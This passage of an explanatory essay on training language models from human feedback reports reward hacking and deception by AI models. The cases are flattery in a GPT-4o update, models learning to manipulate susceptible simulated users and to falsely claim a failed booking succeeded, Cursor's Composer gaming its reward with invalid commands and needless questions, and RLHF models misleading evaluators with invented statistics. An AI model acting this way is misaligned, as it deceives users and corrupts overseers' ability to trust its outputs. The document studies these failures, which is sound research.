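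OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

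This early assessment didn't come from an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't prove that thumbs data alone caused the sycophancy. The episode does show how the usual checks can fail. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

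The test with users was not independent of the training, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback it had just added to the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their votes produces more flattery, and a test that counts votes shows an improvement. A larger test would have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but the testers were judging the behaviour against a standard instead of reacting to a single answer.

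OpenAI afterwards decided that behavioural problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its approval process.

### Users who are easier to influence

A model trained on ratings from recruited raters normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to treat different people differently.

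In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that had already been through safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted support for harmful habits and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models from Google's Gemma family.

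The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the first setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from what they had written about themselves and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice.

It may seem surprising that so small a minority can have this effect. Let s be the share of susceptible users. The average reward is then

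J = (1 − s) · J(others) + s · J(susceptible)

If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, encouraging harmful habits would lose more votes from the majority than it gained from the minority. Once the model can tell them apart, it can raise the second term without lowering the first, which increases the total for any s above zero. A smaller s only means the model gets fewer examples to learn from.

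Such behaviour is difficult to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. At that proportion, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

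Williams and colleagues collected votes from language models instead of real users, and the instructions made some of these simulated users easy to exploit. The study therefore shows what training on such votes can produce, but it doesn't estimate how many real people would vote that way. The GPT-4o episode suggests that some real users do reward agreement, though it provides no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

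Users can also mislead a system on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few hundred malicious feedback examples can change a model's behaviour for everyone, even when mixed with honest feedback. Collecting more votes is a weak defence, because averaging does not remove errors that all push the same way. A company that trains on votes would need to limit the influence of any one account or group of accounts.

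### Suggestions that programmers keep

Programming tools provide the best evidence for learning from users. An editor suggests some code, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or carries on typing, so giving feedback doesn't interrupt the work. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users of JetBrains code editors accept about 30 per cent of the suggestions they see, which is about 300 times the rate at which Meta's users give hearts.

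The code editor Cursor trained its suggestion model, Tab, on these decisions. In September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

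0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's length and other factors.

Cursor avoided the problem of old logs by releasing new versions continually. Giving users a new version and collecting enough reactions for the next update took between one and a half and two hours, so each update used reactions to the current policy.

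The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28 per cent, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions in every 100, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model had mainly learned when not to interrupt, which is a real benefit but different from learning to write better code. The two percentages might easily give the impression that users got more out of the tool.

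Acceptance is also an incomplete measure. GitHub, the Microsoft company that develops Copilot, originally tried to maximise the acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company also began to count the accepted characters that stay in the code. A new model raised that number by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. But rewarding longer suggestions can encourage padding, and early versions trained with reinforcement learning added unnecessary comments to their code.

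Tests of the newest Copilot model, described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, show why one measure of user feedback isn't enough. When Microsoft's engineers first compared the model with the existing system, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but they dismissed 12 per cent more, and 13 per cent fewer accepted characters remained after 30 seconds. Changes to how the editor displayed suggestions largely solved both problems. The engineers also surveyed about 200 active users within the company. Of the 25 who replied, three thought quality had improved and 22 noticed no difference.

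Microsoft trained this model with rewards from a language model that graded suggestions, not directly on users' decisions. It used live tests of users' behaviour to help decide which version to release. A mistake in the behavioural measures could lead Microsoft to choose the wrong version, but the policy couldn't learn to exploit that mistake.

Cursor went further with Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These are small gains from billions of words of interaction, but they could add up if repeated.

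Composer also learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward. It edits files and runs programs by issuing commands in a fixed format, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid command. The model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward, which had made clarifying questions too attractive. Meta had the opposite problem, because its thumbs-up signal undervalued them.

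Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in a live product, because users who want to get something done will notice it. This is plausible when the cheating produces code that doesn't run, but much less plausible when a chatbot flatters users who enjoy it.

### When behaviour is better evidence than an opinion

Programmers' decisions about whether to keep code are informative because anyone who keeps bad code will have to fix it, which gives them a reason to read it first. They can also run the code and delete it if it fails, so retention reflects experience as well as first impressions. eBay's shoppers had a similar reason to choose their search terms carefully, since poor ones would not find the product, but they lost nothing by giving a translation a careless star rating.

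The timing of the measurement matters as much as the kind of signal. In the booking simulation, users gave a thumbs-up before they could discover that they had no ticket. Whether they boarded the flight would have been a far better signal. Copilot checks whether suggested code is still there after 30 seconds and again after five minutes, which catches suggestions that users quickly regret but not a bug that appears a month later. Waiting longer makes the signal more valid, but it leaves more time for other causes to affect the signal and slows training.

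One test of a feedback signal is whether a policy could raise it without helping the user. If a policy can get programmers to keep more of its code only by writing code that works, that signal is safe to train on. If flattery, a cheerful goodbye or avoiding difficult tasks would also raise the signal, a carefully instructed rater may be the better judge. Users' reactions can still help developers choose which answers to examine. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can have trained raters review those answers without rewarding the model for avoiding complaints.

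In translation, the most promising user behaviour to learn from is correction. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested recording how users edit a translation, or whether they copy it unchanged. A professional translator who corrects a machine's draft shows exactly which words were wrong, and has a reputation to protect. A tourist who copies a translation into a message to a hotel also needs it to be right, but can't read it, so the copying shows only that the translation looked trustworthy.

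## Raters who disagree and answers they cannot judge

Collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't help when raters can't judge an answer or when they have good reasons to disagree. A thousand tourists who can't read a translation can't judge it any better than one can, and carefully recruited raters face the same limit when an answer is long or technical. Raters can also reasonably disagree because an answer that suits one reader may not suit another.

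### When a split vote isn't an error

Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in two sentences or in a full page. Sixty per cent of raters mildly prefer the short answer, while 40 per cent have the condition and badly need the details. Say the short answer is worth 1 point more than the long one to each rater in the first group, and the long answer is worth 5 points more to each rater in the second. Averaged over all raters, the long answer is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

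A comparison records only which answer won, so the short answer wins 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's comparisons converges to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the short answer. The standard error of that gap is about 0.20 with 100 comparisons and 0.002 with a million. Extra comparisons make the estimate more precise, but the ranking still reverses the order of average value.

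Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's lead. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the short answer 98 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that everyone is better off with the short answer, but careless raters choose the wrong one 40 per cent of the time. The votes look the same, but now a policy that nearly always gives the short answer is right.

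Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others. The table adds a third answer to the example, a short summary with the details below it.

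| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Summary with details below | 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Long | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 40% |

The combined answer is nearly as good as each group's favourite, but the pooled model puts it second because it is nobody's first choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling does no harm if the hidden influences scatter people's judgements in the same way for every output, as random error roughly does. Outside such cases, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, even from an unlimited number. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot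 learns to mention the grants less.

Ratings can express how strongly people feel, and a regression on accurate ratings converges to the average value. This supports the 2018 study's choice of ratings, although a five-point scale can't express much intensity, and adjusting for each rater's habits may erase real differences in how much is at stake. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

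### How often raters really differ

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39 per cent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth of the cases in each dataset, the request was vague and the two answers reflected different readings of it. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed in only 14 and 24 per cent of cases respectively.

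A reward model trained on the majority's preferences barely reflected these disagreements. On HelpSteer2, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers.

The explanations are the researchers' own readings of the examples, and a plausible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that the disagreement would last. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either-or choices can't show whether it would, but that asking the same person twice can. In the medical example, two different raters disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the split comes from lasting needs, each rater gives the same answer both times, but if it comes from carelessness, raters also contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time. The repeated items in the 2018 study allowed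 this check, and they suggested that lasting personal opinions accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in comparisons.

A third possibility is that many raters have no preference and the form forces them to pick. A "no preference" button, which the 2018 comparison task had, lets them say so. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues had a program decide whether to average the votes, personalise the answer or ask for more information. With anonymous votes alone, the program did little better than chance, and it became reliable only with both repeated judgements and the option to abstain. The simulations optimistically assume that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

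### Reward models for groups and individuals

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. A model that predicted a range, and scored each answer by the bottom of that range, reduced the figure to 13 per cent. It was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers (66 per cent accuracy against 68), and training it didn't require a record of which instruction each rater had followed.

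Comparisons don't fully determine such ranges, however. If an answer's scores have mean r and standard deviation s, the chance that it beats another depends on

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that two coarse labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, remove the ambiguity. Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and that 84 per cent of people would call an answer acceptable and 50 per cent would call it good. On a bell curve, 0 is then one standard deviation below the mean and 1 is at the mean, so the mean r and the standard deviation s both equal 1. The method did better than the alternatives on four datasets with frequent disagreement, but other reward models and language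 models, not people, supplied the coarse labels.

A range shows that people differ but not who wants what. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, built a reward model that adapts to individuals. It learns a set of features φ that all users share, and each user h has a personal list of weights w:

r(x, y, h) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

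If one feature happens to measure detail, the patients in the medical example get a positive weight on it and the other users get a negative one. Adapting to a new user only requires learning new weights, which takes far fewer judgements than learning a whole reward model.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Thirty comparisons were enough for the model to adapt well to a new user. When it then picked the best of up to 40 responses, these artificial users preferred its choices to those of a model that treated all users alike. In a second test, existing reward models stood in for users, and the adaptive model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test used the choices of individual people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using a similar model,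 with weights for each annotator, to assemble juries of simulated annotators.

Their theory also explains why a fixed panel of raters is a limit in itself. If m people each give n judgements, the variance of the overall average is

B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the variance between people's lasting opinions and W is the variance of one person's judgements. Only the second term shrinks when the same people judge more. Take B = 0.1 and W = 1. Sixteen people who give 1,000 judgements each, as in the 2018 rating task, leave a typical error of 0.08. If 1,600 people give 10 each, the total is the same but the error is 0.01. For estimating an average opinion, it is best to ask as many people as possible, but learning what each person wants requires several judgements from everyone.

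Group models therefore need more data in total. If a group makes up 5 per cent of raters and its own reward model needs 2,000 comparisons, a project that recruits raters at random has to collect 40,000. Sharing features reduces the number, but 30 comparisons from each of a million users is still 30 million. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to learn the shared features without recording who gave which judgement. The proof by Saravanan and colleagues implies that a method must rely on assumptions if it has only pairwise choices that aren't linked by rater.

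*MixDPO* (2026) points out that methods for diverse preferences generally assume everyone's preferences are equally strong. In the medical example, even a good group model could therefore learn that 40 per cent of people prefer the long answer without learning how badly they need it, which matters most in that case.

Often it would be easier to ask the user how much detail they want, but current ways of testing chatbots may discourage this. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to vague requests out of 10, answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.9, while answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5.

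### Answers that look right

The second limit applies even when everyone wants the same thing. All users want a program that works, but a rater with ten minutes may not be able to tell whether it does.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what training does in this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and separately with one based on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for this task. Students in a pilot study had checked programs by running a couple of simple tests, so the researchers imitated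 them by rewarding the model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they were right. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
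|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After training, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. With the specific reward, evaluators' judgments became less accurate than random guessing. The trained models invented statistics to support wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that students could check only by running tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58 per cent of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

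Agreement among raters does not show that their verdicts are right. The students' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. Students tended to try similar simple inputs, so they missed the same bugs. If these correlations hold for any number of similar students, averaging the verdicts of unlimited students would raise the correlation with correctness only to 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62.

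### How far the experiment holds up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the story task. The training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

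They repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to read everything.

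The story results are therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but they show what can happen when a grader can't see the evidence, as when a tourist rates a translation. The programming results depend less on these flaws, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged the tangled style. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. It remains unknown whether people would catch the mistakes of a model that is right 72 per cent of the time.

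### Help from AI critics

Raters might judge difficult answers better with help from another model, which could point out flaws, write test cases or argue the opposite side. Some evidence that debate helps comes from a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), which used the same set of stories and supplied the data for Wen and colleagues' specific reward. Two models argued for opposite answers, and the people judging them could not read the story but could see which quotations were genuine. These people were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question.

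This method doesn't reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but it can make each one more reliable. The improvement depends on whether the critic finds the flaws that matter. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that shares the policy's blind spots will miss those errors, and a critic trained on human approval is rewarded for persuading people, just as the policy is. The Skywork annotators guarded against this by checking facts themselves.

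### Written rubrics

A rubric divides quality into specific questions. For a translation, these might be whether every clause of the German appears in the English and whether all the numbers match. The first question would have directed the 2018 raters' attention to omissions, one of the things they disagreed about most. A language model can apply the rubric to any number of outputs.

People still have to write the criteria, weight them and check a sample of the grades. These judgements are few, because their number grows with the kinds of task rather than the number of outputs. Their reliability varies. People easily agree on whether a number matches, but they still disagree on whether brevity matters more than detail. A rubric applies one answer to everyone, though it at least makes the choice visible. Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement either, as the eBay experts showed.

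AI graders can also impose preferences that nobody chose. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 requests in a chatbot benchmark for which their model predicted the most disagreement. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, but the benchmark's AI judge always preferred compliance.

### Answers that a program can check

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on actual correctness. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and the main change for programs was using the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, instead of the two easiest. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after the original training.

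The remaining human judgements are in the tests and answer keys. Each problem has only a few, none are made for individual outputs, and the people making them can take their time. For the story questions, three to five people with no time limit determined each correct answer. The coverage of these judgements matters as much as their accuracy, since the model trained on the two easy tests learned to write programs that only seemed to work, even though the tests were perfectly accurate.

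Much of what people want from language has no such test. A program can check whether a translation preserves numbers, names and required terms, but not whether a joke still works. In the story task, training on correct answers alone left the explanations unconvincing, because nothing rewarded the model for explaining well.

### A small budget for experts

When raters share a mistake, a few better judgements can give a more accurate estimate than many ordinary ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one kind of answer is than another, and ordinary raters again have a random error of 1 point and a shared bias of 0.3. Averaging a thousand of their judgements still leaves an error of 0.30. If unbiased experts with the same random error cost 20 times as much, the same money buys 50 expert judgements, and averaging those leaves an error of 0.14.

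A small set of expert judgements works best for a narrow question. Fifty judgements can't teach a reward model everything about translation, so experts are more useful for verifying difficult cases that then guide cheaper labels, which is how Skywork used its human-verified pairs. Expertise alone doesn't make someone reliable. Reliability also depends on time, access to the evidence and whether the question has a definite answer. A professional translator with the German text can establish that a sentence is missing, but only the reader can say whether they would have preferred a looser translation.

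## What evidence would justify a larger deployment

Suppose a broadband company has a support assistant that answers questions about bills and faults. Paid raters have made 2,000 comparisons between pairs of its answers, and training on them seems to have improved the assistant. The company is now considering paying for 200,000 comparisons. It can test all four premises before spending most of the money. The pass marks below suit this example. Another company might choose different ones, but it should write them down before seeing any results.

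| Premise | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People judge reliably enough | Compare raters' choices with experts' | Raters agree with experts on 75% of clear cases, and on well over half for every common kind of mistake |
| A reward model can learn from few judgements | Predict new raters' choices on new questions | It closes at least half the gap between guessing and the rate at which raters agree with each other |
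| The feedback causes a real improvement | Compare with shuffled judgements and with a supervised system of equal cost | The trained assistant beats both |
| The result carries over to larger scale | Predict a larger run in advance, then release in stages | The prediction holds, the projected further gain is at least 3 points, and serious errors don't increase |

The full study needs 20,000 training judgements, of which 18,000 would be new. The company should buy those 18,000, or 9 per cent of the planned purchase, only if the cheaper checks on the first 2,000 go well.

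### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose evaluators choose between the trained assistant's answers and the current assistant's. With n independent comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5 per cent level detects a difference when the result is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent "power"), the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The margin δ over 50 per cent must therefore be 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which gives

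n = 1.96/δ²

It takes 785 comparisons to distinguish a 55 per cent win rate from an even split, and about 4,900 to distinguish a 52 per cent win rate from one.

Rater noise makes these numbers much larger, because wrong answers in a share q of cases multiply n by 1/(1 − 2q)².

| True win rate | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 310 | 790 |
| 55% | 790 | 1,230 | 3,140 |
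| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 | 19,600 |

Having several people judge each pair reduces noise, but it is an inefficient way to measure a win rate. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. By the same formula, each pair then provides about 1.5 times as much information but needs three times as many labels. Using those labels on three different pairs would provide three times as much information.

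The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If 20 people give 40 verdicts each, verdicts from the same person will be correlated because they reflect that person's tastes. A standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of verdicts per person and c is the correlation between two verdicts from the same person. With m = 40 and c = 0.02, the required number of comparisons rises from 785 to about 1,400. With m = 10 and the same c, it rises to about 930.

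Ignoring such dependence is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, reducing it to the reported value takes four times as many comparisons.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends 90 per cent power, which raises the number of comparisons needed to 2.63/δ², and suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56 per cent, so the full test needs 731 comparisons. But a pilot that small has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50 or 65 per cent. It is safer to set δ to the smallest improvement that would justify a larger deployment.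 Lee's calculation also leaves out ties, so if evaluators call a fifth of pairs equal, they must judge 980 pairs to produce 785 choices.

### Checking the raters

The company first sends 200 of its 2,000 pairs back to their original raters at least a week later, and also to other raters. This separates carelessness from lasting differences of opinion.

It then asks two experienced support engineers to judge 400 pairs, using the customer's account and fault records. Where the engineers agree, their choice serves as the correct answer. Half the pairs come from ordinary conversations, and the other half contain planted mistakes of four kinds, with 50 pairs for each. For example, one answer might contain a made-up refund rule while the other states the real one. Fifty pairs are just enough to tell a 70 per cent success rate from guessing.

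The raters' results on the planted mistakes matter more than their overall score. Raters who agree with the engineers 80 per cent of the time could still usually prefer the friendly answer with the invented refund rule. Another 198,000 comparisons from them would then teach the assistant to invent refund rules. The company would have to give the raters the refund policy and test them again before buying more comparisons.

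Statistical methods can't replace the engineers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each rater's reliability along with item quality, which makes rankings less sensitive to noisy raters. But if most raters share a mistake, a rater who notices it may look unreliable.

Raters' standards can also change during a long project. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and found that raters' preference between them stayed roughly constant. The broadband company could run the same check with answers from its current assistant and an older version.

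### Measuring the learning curve

The company trains the assistant on 200, 630, 2,000, 6,300 and 20,000 judgements, each amount about 3.2 times the last. A constant ratio suits a curve that rises with the logarithm of the data, because it spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic scale.

The experiment repeats the training five times at each budget, with a different random starting point each time. At budgets below 20,000 judgements, each run also uses a different random selection of judgements. If the true win rates of such runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, evaluating a single run with 800 comparisons gives a standard error of 2.7 points, while dividing those comparisons among five runs gives 2.0. Dividing 2,000 comparisons among the five runs reduces it to 1.4. At that rate, evaluating all five budgets requires 10,000 comparisons, half the number of judgements used for training.

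Suppose the win rates against the current assistant come out as follows.

| Training judgements | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 51.0% |
| 630 | 53.0% |
| 2,000 | 54.5% |
| 6,300 | 56.5% |
| 20,000 | 58.3% predicted, 58.0% measured |

A straight line fitted to the first four results against the logarithm of the budget rises by 1.8 points per step and predicts 58.3 per cent for the fifth. The company records this prediction before it trains on all 20,000. The measured result should fall within about 4.4 points of the prediction, allowing for error in both.

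The measured 58.0 passes, but so would 56.5, which would mean no improvement since the previous budget, so the test can detect a collapse but not a plateau. To look for a plateau, evaluators should compare the 20,000-judgement system directly with the 2,000-judgement one. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the 20,000-judgement system should win about 53.5 per cent of the time, and detecting that takes roughly 1,600 comparisons (ignoring variation between runs). Detecting the same difference from each system's win rate against the current assistant would take about 6,300.

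With the fifth result included, the straight line predicts 61.6 per cent for 200,000 judgements, and the square-root-of-log curve that Aouad and colleagues proposed predicts 60.8. The last 180,000 judgements would add about 3 or 3.5 points, no more than the 1,800 judgements between 200 and 2,000 added. Even if the straight line is the right shape, the gain could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 points, so the result is borderline for a pass mark of 3. The company would do better to buy enough judgements to reach the next step, 63,000, and make a new prediction than to buy all 200,000.

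Research on how language models improve with size and computing power also suggests caution about long extrapolations. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on predicting a model's performance on particular tasks from that of smaller models. The results closely fit a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

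*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more encouraging. It predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 3 points would be as large as the gain the broadband company hopes for. Going from 20,000 judgements to 200,000 is also a tenfold increase, larger than the 6.7-fold range in the paper.

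*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that even models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, though it too advises care in extrapolating. None of the three studies varied the amount of human feedback, but the point about tuning applies directly. If the company chooses its training settings at 2,000 judgements and reuses them at the other budgets, results there may be worse than they could be, which would bend the curve.

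### Controls and a supervised rival

The company also trains on shuffled choices at 2,000 and 20,000 judgements. It should also test a carefully written prompt without any training. If either performs as well as training on real feedback, the learning curve does not measure the value of the judgements.

The eBay study shows how much a system can improve for reasons other than the feedback. In one experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the logged translations with five-star ratings and used them as if they were reference translations, in a mixture of supervised training and reinforcement learning. The system's score rose from 28.4 to 34.4 BLEU. With the same number of translations chosen at random, it rose to 34.2, which was not significantly lower. Almost all of the gain therefore came from seeing product titles rather than from the ratings.

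The company also has to consider what else the money could buy. Suppose a comparison costs $2 and an engineer charges $20 to write an example answer. The $40,000 for 20,000 comparisons would then pay for 2,000 example answers, which the company could use to train a system with supervised learning.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways to divide a training budget between written answers and comparisons. It covered over 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and models below 10 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, supervised training on written answers alone did best. With larger budgets, a mixture usually did best, often one with more comparisons than written answers. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

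These results are only a rough guide for the broadband company. The main experiments assumed that a written answer and a comparison cost the same, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they had more to learn from written examples than a working assistant would. Still, the results are a good reason to include a mixture of the two among the alternatives.

Even strong studies often lack this test. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries, because their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labellers' time. They trained their supervised models on summaries by Reddit users instead. The study therefore shows that training with feedback worked better than only imitating the available examples, but not that collecting comparisons was the best use of the money.

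### How hard to train

The company needs to tune the KL penalty separately for each number of judgements, because a policy trained on fewer judgements has to stay closer to its starting point. It tries five penalties at 2,000 judgements and, after recording its prediction, at 20,000. The starting guess, from the theory of Aouad and colleagues, is that the divergence budget should grow in line with log(pM). Ten times as many judgements raise that logarithm by 2.3, whatever the value of p.

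People have to judge the results, as labellers did when Stiennon and colleagues tested an earlier version of their reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries the labellers liked less.

Choosing the setting with the highest measured win rate out of five tends to overstate how good it is. With 400 comparisons per setting, each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Even if all five settings were equally good, the highest measured win rate would be about 2.9 points too high on average, nearly as much as the gain from a tenfold increase in judgements. The company therefore needs a new set of comparisons to measure the setting it chooses.

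### New evaluators and new questions

The final evaluators should be people whose choices didn't train the reward model, because the assistant may have learned the original raters' particular tastes. The evaluators also shouldn't know which system wrote which answer.

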